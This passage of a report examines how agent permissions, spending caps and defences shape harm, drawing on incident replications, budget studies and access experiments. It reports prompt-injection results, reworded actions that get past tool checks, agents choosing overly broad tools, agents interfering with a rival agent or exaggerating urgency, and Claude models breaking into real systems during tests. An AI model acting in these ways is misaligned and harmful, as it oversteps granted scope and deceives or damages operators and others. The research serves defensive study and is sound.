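Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models on them, normally three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna had the lowest rate in incident sessions, causing harm in 64 of 357, and it caused harm in 1 of 549 control sessions.

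The harm rate in the controls is low partly by design, because a control passes the checks only if even reckless behaviour causes no harm. The low rate confirms that the harm in the rebuilt incidents depends on the hazard. The rate at which the models ran into avoidable hazards is more informative.

ROGUE-AI's headline result is that 89% of the replications reproduced the reported harm. The five models produced harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23, including the wallet transfer, which the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated. Sixteen more worked only after the builders gave the agent more turns, restored a missing detail of the product or removed something the report did not contain. No model reproduced the last 12. The 89% is therefore the share of reported accidents that at least one model could be made to repeat, not the chance that a recent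 agent will repeat one.

### The setting mattered more than the model

Whether a session was harmful depended mostly on the situation in which the agent worked. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explain 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the 108 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the remaining 39.

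This is encouraging for operators, who control much of that situation. However, the replications differ in their tasks, tools and wording as well as in permissions, so the 75% can't be attributed to permissions alone. The 2% also depends on which models were tested. Older models repeated 23 accidents that all five main models avoided, so a wider selection would have shown a larger difference between models. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same replications.

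Grouping incidents by cause shows the effect of permissions more clearly. The table shows the share of incident sessions with harm for three of the causes. An untrusted component is a tool or add-on that was malicious from the start or changed after the user approved it.

| Model | Injected instructions | Unchecked authority | Untrusted component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 32% | 49% |
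| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 43% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 29% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 44% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 43% | 67% |

For every model, unchecked authority led to harm more often than injected instructions did. A model can resist injected instructions and still publish, spend or delete something it shouldn't, because its permissions allow it.

The low figures for injection should be read with some caution. Twelve of those replications copy published attacks on commercial products, and they caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. But the planted text reached the model in just 108 of the 166 sessions with a log, so the other 58 did not test whether the model would resist it.

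Untrusted components also involve an attacker, and they did the most harm of all, so the results do not show that attackers matter less than accidents overall. Across all the replications with an attacker, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly or clearly more harm than in those without one. Installing an add-on effectively grants its author access, because the agent follows the author's setup steps. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious installer in all three of its main sessions that included one.

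### Written rules compared with limits outside the model

An operator can tell an agent not to do something or make it unable to. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested the first approach on 7 to 11 replications per model, choosing ones in which that model had repeatedly caused harm. With no changes, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. In the replications that had a rule, the rate was still 67% to 80% when the user's message restated it.

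A more specific warning worked better. When a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence (for example, that the tests would drop the production database), Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. For the other four models, the rate was as high as 62%. Notes of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the harm rate between 83% and 98%, so the reduction came from the warning's content rather than the interruption.

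The transcripts suggest that general rules did so little because the agents did not recognise the hazard. Across 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's text never identified the hazard before the harmful step, although a tool output had already shown it in 64 of them. A rule against deleting live data does not help an agent that does not realise running the tests will delete it. Written rules may change the probability of a failure, but they do not change how much damage it can do.

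Several of the defences that incident reports or vendors recommended actually limit permissions. The next table shows the combined results for all five models. Its last column covers adaptive variants, in which the researchers changed the form of the action to get around the defence but kept the harmful outcome.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | With an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
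| Tool-layer checks, such as allowlists, spending caps and narrower credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking, which follows where information came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |

These rows cover different replications, so they do not rank the defences exactly. The researchers ran defences on only 62 of the 108 replications. The five models did no harm in 51 of the 108 even without a defence, so some of the defended sessions may have been harmless anyway.

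Tool-layer checks worked well until the action changed form. In one replication, a check blocked web pages that were off limits to automated visitors under the site's rules. When the researchers moved the same data to a page that the rules did not list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions, so the agent had broader access than the check appeared to allow.

The scope of an approval can matter just as much. In another replication, a user approved a tool and its supplier later changed the tool's description. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which the system checked at every call. An administrator might describe both settings as "approved tools only", despite the large difference in harm.

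Requiring confirmation prevented all harm, but the simulated user approved only actions requested in the task. A real user who is tired or hurried may approve others, so zero harm is a best case.

Confirmation also reduced task completion for one model, GPT-5.6-luna, which finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence and 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking. Wang, Alam and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped to wait for an answer or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, finished 21 of 27 with confirmation and 154 of 234 without. Because the tasks differed between the groups, these figures do not show that confirmation helps these models, but they also provide no evidence that it hinders every agent.

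### Two settings and a yes-or-no outcome

ROGUE-AI comes closer to a harm curve than any of the catalogues, but the hazard in each replication is either present or absent. The tests write to either the live database or a temporary one. As in *AURA-Eval*, two settings are too few to show the shape of the curve.

The outcome is equally coarse. Each session counts as harmful or harmless, so losing one record would count the same as losing all 1,206. The results therefore measure the probability of failure, not average severity or tail loss. To get a harm curve from the Replit replication, a researcher could let the agent's tests reach one live table, then five, then fifty, and count the records lost at each step. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who point out that safety benchmarks for agents keep the user's role fixed, similarly propose holding the model and task constant while varying how much the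 agent may do.

The details of a rebuild also affect whether an incident repeats. A different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first rebuilds. The overall rates of harm were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But the two versions gave the same result on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since each version ran only about three times. Even so, two operators who each build one test of the same permission from the same description could get different answers.

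Finally, the harm rates may not carry over to the products people use. Wang, Alam and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, through ten of the replications with their approval prompts switched off. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all from the same replication, in which the agent copies files that are only empty placeholders for documents stored online, then deletes the originals. In the Replit case, both stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze.

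The products don't seem to explain the low rates, because in the researchers' own test system one of the same two models did harm in 3 of 30 sessions and the other in 4 of 30. The two models mostly handled these ten replications well. But each product was tested on each replication only three times, and even 15 sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%.

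## Does the expected loss grow faster than the spending limit?

ROGUE-AI's replications compare only two settings, but for money we can derive part of the harm curve without testing, because a cap limits the loss to a known amount. The money a runaway agent pays out never grows faster than its cumulative cap. However, the further damage those payments cause can grow faster, and so can the chance that someone attacks the agent.

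### The loss that a cap lets through

Suppose an agent has started to fail and would lose L dollars if nobody stopped it, where L varies from one failure to the next. Under a cumulative cap of c dollars it loses L or c, whichever is smaller, so the average severity is

E[min(L, c)],

where E means the average over all such failures.

When the cap rises from $100 to $101, failures that would have cost less than $100 still cost the same, while each failure that would have gone past $101 costs one dollar more. The extra dollar therefore raises the average loss per failure by roughly one dollar times the share of failures that would have gone past the cap. In symbols, the slope of the curve at c is P(L > c). This share can't increase as the cap rises, so the curve is concave. Expected harm has the same shape, provided the chance of a failure doesn't depend on the cap.

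Suppose the chance that a failure would cost more than x dollars is x^(−0.5) for x above 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses stay fairly common. One failure in ten would cost more than $100, and one in a hundred would cost more than $10,000. Every failure costs at least the first dollar, and adding up the slopes from 1 to c gives another 2(√c − 1), so the average severity is 2√c − 1.

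| Cap | Failures that reach the cap | Average severity | Tail loss (worst 1% of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100% | $1 | $1 |
| $100 | 10% | $19 | $100 |
| $10,000 | 1% | $199 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1,999 | $190,000 |

Raising the cap from $100 to $10,000 makes the average failure about ten times as expensive, but it makes the tail loss a hundred times as large, because the worst 1% of failures all reach the cap at any setting up to $10,000. For a small shop that has to plan around tail loss, the harm curve is therefore a straight line over this range, not concave.

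The average severity curve isn't flat at low spending limits either. It is steepest at the first dollar and flattens only at high limits, where most failures would have ended before reaching the cap.

A low range of spending caps can still count as flat if failures are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails and the operator tolerates an expected harm of one cent per run. Every cap up to about $2,550 then keeps expected harm within that tolerance, although $2,550 is not a threshold.

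Expected loss rises in steps rather than smoothly when payments can't be divided. If an agent can only issue refunds of $40, a $39 cap prevents any loss but also blocks every legitimate refund.

### Costs beyond the money paid out

The formula includes only the dollars that leave the account. Suppose losing $5,000 would force a shop to close, and the closure would cost its owner another $100,000. With the failures in the table, the average severity is about $140 under a $4,999 cap. Under a $5,000 cap, 1.4% of failures close the shop, and the average jumps to about $1,555. This is a true threshold, and the owner can find it in the shop's accounts without testing the agent.

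A payment can also create a liability larger than itself. If an agent puts down a $20 deposit on a $10,000 order, the shop may owe the rest. Other transactions give the agent new powers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a free account can give an agent authority without using any of its budget, and that a refund can return the money while the login the agent bought keeps working. A spending limit of zero dollars would not prevent the agent from opening the free account.

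A higher spending cap may also make failure more likely, because attackers have more to gain. If the frequency of attacks rises in proportion to the cap, and a successful attacker takes the full amount, expected harm grows with the square of the cap, so a hundredfold increase in the cap multiplies expected harm by ten thousand. The proportional rise in attacks is an assumption, and real attackers might respond less.

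Other attackers try to waste an agent's money rather than take it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who plant oversized documents or repeated error messages so that an agent spends more on model calls. It cites earlier work in which such attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. A low cap limits the bill, but it also makes the budget run out sooner, which helps an attacker who wants to stop the agent from working.

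### Many payments below the limit

The concave curve applies to a cap on total spending. If an operator limits only the size of each payment, an agent that makes n bad payments at the limit m loses n × m, so every extra dollar on the limit adds n dollars to the loss.

The same problem arises when software limits how often each step of a task may run. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines systems in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier one and restore its allowance of attempts. If each step has its own limit on these repairs, two steps can keep repairing each other forever while both still have allowance left. A single limit R on repairs across the whole task prevents this. The task can then make at most R + 1 times the number of attempts allowed without repairs, so a task with 12 permitted attempts and three repairs stops after at most 48.

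A limit on each payment can also lead an agent to split a purchase. An agent that may not spend $900 at once could finish its task with three payments of $300, without intending to evade the rule. People with delegated spending authority can do the same, and the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, has long barred officials from breaking up a large purchase merely to use the simpler procedures allowed below a threshold. Splitting tends to leave a cluster of purchases just under the limit, which an operator can look for in an agent's payment history.

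### Sixty-three budget overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued cases in which agents ran up unexpected bills, mostly for model calls. Khan chose 21 software projects for building agents, each with at least 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, that offered a budget setting or had a reported problem with runaway costs. Khan searched their public problem reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates found. Of these 110, 63 are confirmed overruns. The other 47 are mostly developers' admissions that a spending control was missing or broken, or requests to add one.

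The most common mechanism, found in 27 of the 110 entries, is a retry loop, in which an agent repeats a step and pays for every attempt. In another 22 entries, the software failed to show costs correctly. The text sent to the model kept growing in 13, the software lacked a working budget control in 12, and handing work to several agents caused the problem in 11. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed with Khan only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

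If each call resends all the text before it, the agent's bill grows faster with every call. The tenth call costs about ten times as much as the first. Together, ten calls cost about 55 times as much as the first, and twenty cost about 210 times as much. The loss is therefore convex in the number of steps, but still concave in the dollar cap, because the cap stops the agent at the same amount however quickly it gets there.

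Most entries give no dollar figure. The largest reported loss is about $2,150, spent by one user over a few days, and another user lost $235 in four days. The other amounts are $2.70, $4.85, $4.99, $13.55, $83 and a little over $100. Half of these eight amounts are below $15, and the largest makes up more than four fifths of their sum. Eight amounts that people chose to report can't establish a distribution, though these are consistent with a heavy tail.

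They also can't give us the P(L > c) that the formula needs. Users usually stopped these agents when they noticed the bill, so the amounts depend on how soon someone looked as well as on how much the agent would have spent. Khan makes no claim about how common overruns are, and the catalogue leaves out agents that stayed within budget. Developers fixed several of the faults within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented the overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

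### Three agents and one budget

A cap bounds the loss only if the software enforces it at the right moment. Khan tested this with three agents that worked at the same time and shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent estimated that its call to the model would cost 31 units, but the actual cost was 23.

In the faulty version, an agent checked that enough money remained, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three agents checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and spent 69 units. In the corrected version, an agent locked the budget and set aside 31 units before making its call. The second agent found 29 units left and had to stop.

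| How the agents shared the budget | Budget | Agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record afterwards, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Set money aside under a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allowances of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allowances of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the models to give nearly identical answers, so the 30 runs amount to one demonstration repeated. The overspend was only 15%, but it would grow with the number of agents. If fifty agents all checked the budget at once, they would spend 1,150 units from a budget of 60.

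The lock can also block calls that the budget would cover. Two calls at 23 units each would have fitted, but the cautious estimate allowed only one. Khan's default method sets aside about six times the true cost on average, so an operator who uses it has to grant a larger allowance or accept that the agent will sometimes stop early.

A single agent can also overspend if its spending is checked too late. In a test with a two-cent cap and an agent stuck in a retry loop, each of five common controls went over budget in all 30 of its runs. Three of them counted turns or steps instead of money, and in a related test such counters let spending reach almost fourteen times the cap. The other two tracked money but checked it only after each call had returned. Khan's version, which set money aside before each call, never went over. Many companies rely on a monthly budget, which has an even longer delay.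 Microsoft notes that such a cap takes effect only after the run that overspent has finished.

### The $441,000 transfer

In February 2026 the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde its own social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. Strangers then created a joke currency named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash wrote under the name pashpashpash, describes how the agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this currency and sending it to people who begged for money online.

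After a crash, Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit again from these, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. Early reports suggested a misplaced decimal point, and Pash at first suspected an attack, but his final explanation mentions neither.

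The size of the loss depends on how the tokens are valued. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts them at $441,788, while the news site ForkLog puts them at about $250,000. The recipient's sale brought in only about $40,000, because selling a large holding quickly drives down its price. SolanaFloor reports in *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* that the recipient sold all the tokens, but Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold only some. A harm curve based on these figures would need one rule for valuing losses, since the highest figure is about eleven times the lowest.

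The company Edge & Node blames the incident on the lack of a hard limit on transaction size. A $500 limit on each transfer would have stopped more than 99.8% of the loss. The wallet software would have had to convert tokens into dollars at the current price, because their value changes by the hour and a limit on the number of tokens wouldn't reliably limit the loss. The agent could still have given away $500 repeatedly, so it also needed a cap on the total.

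An agent's balance is a poor substitute for a spending cap when other people can add to it. Pash had deposited $50,000, and an operator might reasonably have treated that as the most the agent could lose. The gift from strangers raised the possible loss almost tenfold, though nobody had changed the agent's permissions.

Nobody reversed the transfer. The publicity brought in trading fees, and by the end of the weekend the wallet held more than $300,000. That was luck, and an operator could not count on it happening again.

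### Setting money aside before the agent pays

Systems designed for agent payments use the same remedy as Khan's locked budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes it for an agent that pays merchants through cards or payment orders with a maximum amount. Before asking the payment company to issue a card, the system records the payee and the maximum in a ledger, which it does only if all the maximums together stay within the budget. It never deletes or lowers an entry, and a repeated request reuses the old entry's number, so the payment company does not treat it as a second payment. Because no card can be charged more than its entry allows, the total charges can't exceed the budget.

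*Provable Authority* (2026) uses the example of an invented company whose agent has limits of $5,000 and $25,000. For a $3,800 payment, the ledger checks the remaining allowance and reserves the money in one indivisible step. If two requests compete for an allowance that covers only one, the ledger rejects the other. A proposed $50,000 payment to a new supplier goes to two people for approval.

*Concordat* (2026), a software tool for coordinating agents, takes a helper agent's allowance out of its parent's, so the two can't spend the same money. In an early version, a parent could raise its own spending cap by giving a helper a negative allowance. The developers fixed this in the next version.

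Money often has to stay reserved after the agent stops. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment and receives no reply. Pausing the agent prevents new requests, but the hotel payment may still go through minutes later. The paper's system therefore keeps claimed money reserved even after the operator withdraws the agent's allowance. If an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget, only the other $200 is free for new work.

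Many caps also reset. *APEX* (2026) combines limits on requests with a daily budget, and *AESP* (2026) uses daily, weekly and monthly limits. If nobody checks the spending for a month, a daily cap of $2,000 allows a loss of up to $60,000. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent can also spend $4,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. *AESP* prevents this by counting spending over a rolling window, such as the last 24 hours. For the cost of model calls, Chen and colleagues give each part of a task a single allowance that retries cannot renew.

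### Spending outside the ledger

A correctly enforced cap limits only the payments that pass through it. Nandi and colleagues simulated two payment histories that looked identical to their service. The total was 200 cents in one and 300 cents in the other, where another payment had bypassed the service. No one could have told them apart by inspecting the ledger, so an operator has to make sure that the agent has no second card, key or account to pay from.

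The ledger also needs accurate prices. Khan simulated a model provider that reported only half of what it charged, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over their cap. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every third call cut the average excess to 23%.

A payment can be within budget and correctly recorded but still be wrong. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* cites tests in which text written by a merchant steered an agent's choice of purchase, yet the resulting payment was properly signed and passed the payment system's checks. The cap still limits how much the agent can spend, but it doesn't ensure that the user wanted the purchase.

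## Does damage jump when an agent's access widens?

Access widens in discrete grants, and each new grant may let the agent do a new kind of damage or add no harm. Harm can therefore stay level through ten grants and jump at the eleventh, as it jumped when the refund agent could both pay refunds and change bank details.

### Two safe grants that are dangerous together

Suppose the hypothetical refund shop runs a second copy of its agent in the back office. This copy reads the forms that customers enclose with returned goods and drafts recommendations for staff, but never talks to customers. The shop is considering giving it two more permissions, one to read the records of all 30,000 customers and one to send email to any address.

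An agent with access only to customer records can put private details into a draft where they don't belong, but only staff will see them. If it has only email, it can send a stranger something embarrassing, but it has almost nothing private to send. If it has both, an instruction planted in a single return form could make it email the whole customer list to a thief.

Let H be the worst loss, and suppose it is $0 with neither grant, $100 with the records, $500 with email and $200,000 with both. The part of the loss that comes from the combination is

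H(both) − H(records) − H(email) + H(neither) = $199,400.

A shop that tested each grant separately and added up the results would expect a loss of $600.

Suppose the shop could give this agent eleven grants, and these two are the only dangerous pair. If the shop adds grants in random order, the two can fall in any of 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs of positions, and k(k − 1) of these lie within the first k. The chance that the agent holds both after k grants is therefore k(k − 1)/110.

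| Grants given (k) | Chance that the agent holds both |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 8 | 51% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 11 | 100% |

Each company's harm curve jumps at some point as it grants an agent more permissions. But if many companies grant permissions in different orders, the average of their curves is convex and has no threshold. Data pooled across companies could therefore hide the jump in each company's curve.

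Testing every combination of grants soon becomes impractical. Eleven grants form 55 pairs and 165 triples, and a twelfth adds eleven more pairs. An operator can shorten the list by identifying which grants let the agent read secret information, which let it send information out, and which expose it to text from strangers.

Some permissions also give an agent access beyond what was explicitly granted. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of permission to read email, which an agent can use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Those links may open accounts that the administrator never meant to include. By contrast, an agent with an administrator role may already have access to everything, so further permissions add nothing. The harm curve is then flat for the same reason as the curve for the drained refund account.

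### Replaying one action under different credentials

If a researcher runs an agent once with broad access and once with narrow access, the model may choose different actions in the two runs, so the comparison mixes the effect of access with chance. Hagverdiyev (2026) avoided this in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* by recording each action once and replaying it.

In each test, a model received a task, such as summarising a report, and fetched a document containing a planted instruction, such as to delete the file. The test system recorded the model's next request and submitted it under four sets of credentials, resetting the environment to the same state each time. One set was valid for any action on any resource. The other three allowed only the actions and resources that the task needed, and differed in how they enforced this limit.

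Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran each ten times on five small models with three to eight billion parameters. The table shows how often a harmful request went through, as a share of the valid decisions a model made after reading the planted text.

| Model | Broad access | Access limited to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 0% |
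| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.9% | 0% |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their task. Under broad access, 1,649 of these went through, and the rest failed for reasons other than their credentials. Narrow credentials blocked all 2,054, even though the models had chosen just as badly. The roughly 2,460 requests that the task allowed were never blocked by the narrow credentials.

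Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly working check had to score zero, because the same list of permitted actions defined both what counted as harm and what the narrow credentials allowed. Hagverdiyev also wrote the lists by hand for known tasks, whereas an operator would have to work out the right scope from whatever a user asks.

The main experiment also did not check whether the agents finished their work. After a refusal, the models' next step was safe in 54% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of credential, but a safe step can still leave the task undone. A small additional test measured completion on six tasks. When the test system planted attacks, the agent completed 5 of 24 runs with broad access and 6 of 24 with narrow access. This is too few runs to show whether narrow access reduces completion.

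Restricting an agent to the right action doesn't limit how often it performs that action. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice without exceeding its scope. A cumulative spending cap could limit the loss from such repeats.

The experiment compares only the narrowest useful access with unrestricted access, so the jump could lie anywhere between them. The requests are on record, so a researcher could replay them under credentials that widen by one grant at a time. That would trace a harm curve for access without running a model again, as long as wider access did not change what the models chose to do.

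### Agents that use access they don't need

Wider access may well change those choices. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pick powerful tools even when no attacker is involved. Each of 544 simulated tasks came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens the user's email and files. The agent had up to five turns. The narrow tools sometimes failed temporarily, for instance with connection errors.

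Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while a narrow one was still untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Part of this is ordinary persistence, since a person whose calendar tool had just failed twice might also try something else. Yang and colleagues also measured choices rather than damage. The result still matters for an operator who adds a broad tool as a fallback. The agent may ignore that tool until an unrelated service goes down, so a test run while every service is working would show a flatter harm curve than the operator will get.

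Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their unneeded use of broad tools. For Ministral-8B, such training cut the score on a benchmark of harmful tasks from 67.4% to 10.5%, but unneeded use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, unneeded use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer narrow tools, its rate fell to 27%. An operator can bring the rate to zero without any training by removing the broad tool.

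Rates are higher when agents are attacked. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to 122 working tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. They combined 100 ordinary requests with 50 malicious instructions and ran 500 of the combinations on each of four models in each of two modes. Attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agent decided each step as it went and in 79.05% when it wrote a plan first, an average of 84.8%.

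Zhang and colleagues gave the agents no defences and did not vary their access, so the figures don't show how much damage narrower access would prevent. The figures are also far above the 0% to 28% that the ROGUE-AI replications found for injected instructions. Those replications used different attacks and mostly different models, and a success rate from one set of attacks is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

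How an agent sees its options can change the probability of harm, even when its permissions stay the same. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two agents share a system for building and releasing software. Each was responsible for its own release, but the system let either cancel the other's work. Kanchi varied whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other's work, and whether the text stated what the agent would gain.

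With a competitive reward and a stated gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs when the action was on the list and in none of 52 when it wasn't, even though the tool was available throughout. DeepSeek V3.2 interfered in 48 runs and GLM-5 in 18 when the action was listed, and neither interfered when it wasn't. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of their 100 combined runs, some of which listed the action. A harm curve for access therefore applies to a particular model and the way its tools are presented.

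In a second test, with a queue of security incidents, Kanchi added a program that blocked an agent from acting on the other agent's incident. This cut the number of runs in which the other agent missed an avoidable deadline from 15 of 40 to zero for Sonnet 4.5, and from 14 of 40 to zero for DeepSeek. Some harm is still possible even when an agent's scope is correctly enforced. In this test, an agent could still exaggerate the urgency of its own incident to jump the queue, and the program could not detect this.

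Kanchi argues that organisations can't rewrite permissions for every task because assignments change by the hour. This is a serious objection to the narrow credentials in Hagverdiyev's experiment. But the program in Kanchi's test needed only an up-to-date list of who was responsible for what, so keeping that list current is harder than enforcing it.

### Intended and actual scope

An agent's intended scope is what the operator believes it can reach. Its actual scope also includes anything it can reach through leftover passwords, shared accounts and open connections. Kanchi recounts a case from Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. An agent whose only job was to sort incoming problem reports shared credentials with the system that publishes new releases, so its actual scope included publishing. An attacker redirected the agent through prompt injection, and the compromise led to an unauthorised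 release.

Such gaps seem to be common, although the figures come from companies that sell tools for closing them. The security company Tenable reports that 65% of organisations have forgotten cloud credentials tied to high-risk accounts. In a separate analysis, it found that 18% had overly powerful roles that Amazon's AI services could take on. A leftover key may also give an agent access to backups.

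An agent's access can be wider than intended even when every credential is correct. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open without the knowledge of Anthropic or the partner that built the tests. In September 2026, Anthropic described a fourth case with the same cause.

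These tests were supposed to run without internet access. A plot of damage against the intended setting would have shown severe harm at the lowest level of access, and readers might have concluded that cutting off the internet does nothing to reduce harm.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection let the models reach the systems, and their biased reasoning and recklessness explain what they did there. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned.

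However, knowing the actual scope doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. An operator can at least find out the actual scope by trying to reach off-limits resources from inside the agent's environment. Anthropic lists checking every internet connection before testing as one of the steps that could have prevented its incidents.

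### Least privilege and idle permissions

The standard advice on access is to give every program and user only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

An extra grant in the flat region adds no harm now, but it can become dangerous later in combination with another grant. If the shop cuts its agent from eleven grants to the six it uses, the number of pairs to worry about falls from 55 to 15.

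People hold far more access than they use. Microsoft (2021) found that, across more than 150 organisations, over 90% of identities (the accounts of people and programs) used less than 5% of their permissions. In a follow-up covering more than 500 risk assessments, Microsoft reported that identities used only 1% of their permissions and that more than half had access to everything. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the data-security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Workers used 4% of the permissions over 90 days, and 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

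An unused permission may still be necessary, since three months of records can miss an annual audit or a rare emergency. The counts also give a trivial permission the same weight as a dangerous one. But they show why experience with human staff is a poor guide for agents. Permissions do little damage while people ignore them, so a company could widen its employees' access for years and see a flat harm curve. The tool choices that Yang and colleagues observed suggest that an agent with the same permissions would use more of them.

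Temporary access, often called just-in-time access, is permission granted for one task and then withdrawn. It appears to be uncommon. In a survey of 1,000 technology and security chiefs by the software company CloudEagle.ai, reported by TechRadar, 15% used temporary access throughout their company and 5% actively enforced least privilege.

If the back-office agent has access to customer records only for the half hour a day it needs them, a thief who steals its credential can't use it to read them the rest of the day. Temporary access doesn't protect against mistakes the agent makes during that half hour. It also may not separate a dangerous pair of permissions. An agent that reads the records at ten o'clock and keeps notes can still leak what it read when it gets permission to send email at eleven, so the shop would have to clear the notes as well.

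Network segmentation, which divides a network into parts that can't reach one another, makes the jump in damage smaller but doesn't necessarily change which grant causes it. If the shop splits its 30,000 customers evenly among three databases with separate credentials, an agent with access to one database can leak at most 10,000 records. An agent with a credential that opens all three could still leak all 30,000.

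The advice to narrow access is much stronger than the data on whether doing so reduces losses. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excessive permissions as a cause. But Microsoft's figures suggest that most organisations have excessive permissions, including many without a breach, so the survey can't show that excess access makes a breach more likely.

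Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) covers the 50 largest cyber incidents that affected several organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 account for 99% of the recorded losses. This fits the idea that trusted access produces the worst losses. However, the study includes only the largest incidents and leaves out companies that gave partners the same access and lost nothing.

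### What a larger data breach costs

Researchers have better loss figures for one measure of access, the number of personal records a breach exposes. For years the usual estimate was a fixed cost per record, which makes the harm curve a straight line. The estimate was based on surveys by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and the US figure was $188 in 2013 and $201 in 2014.

Jay Jacobs tested this on Ponemon's own data from 115 US breaches, in Data Driven Security's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach*. The best of the formulas that Jacobs tried was

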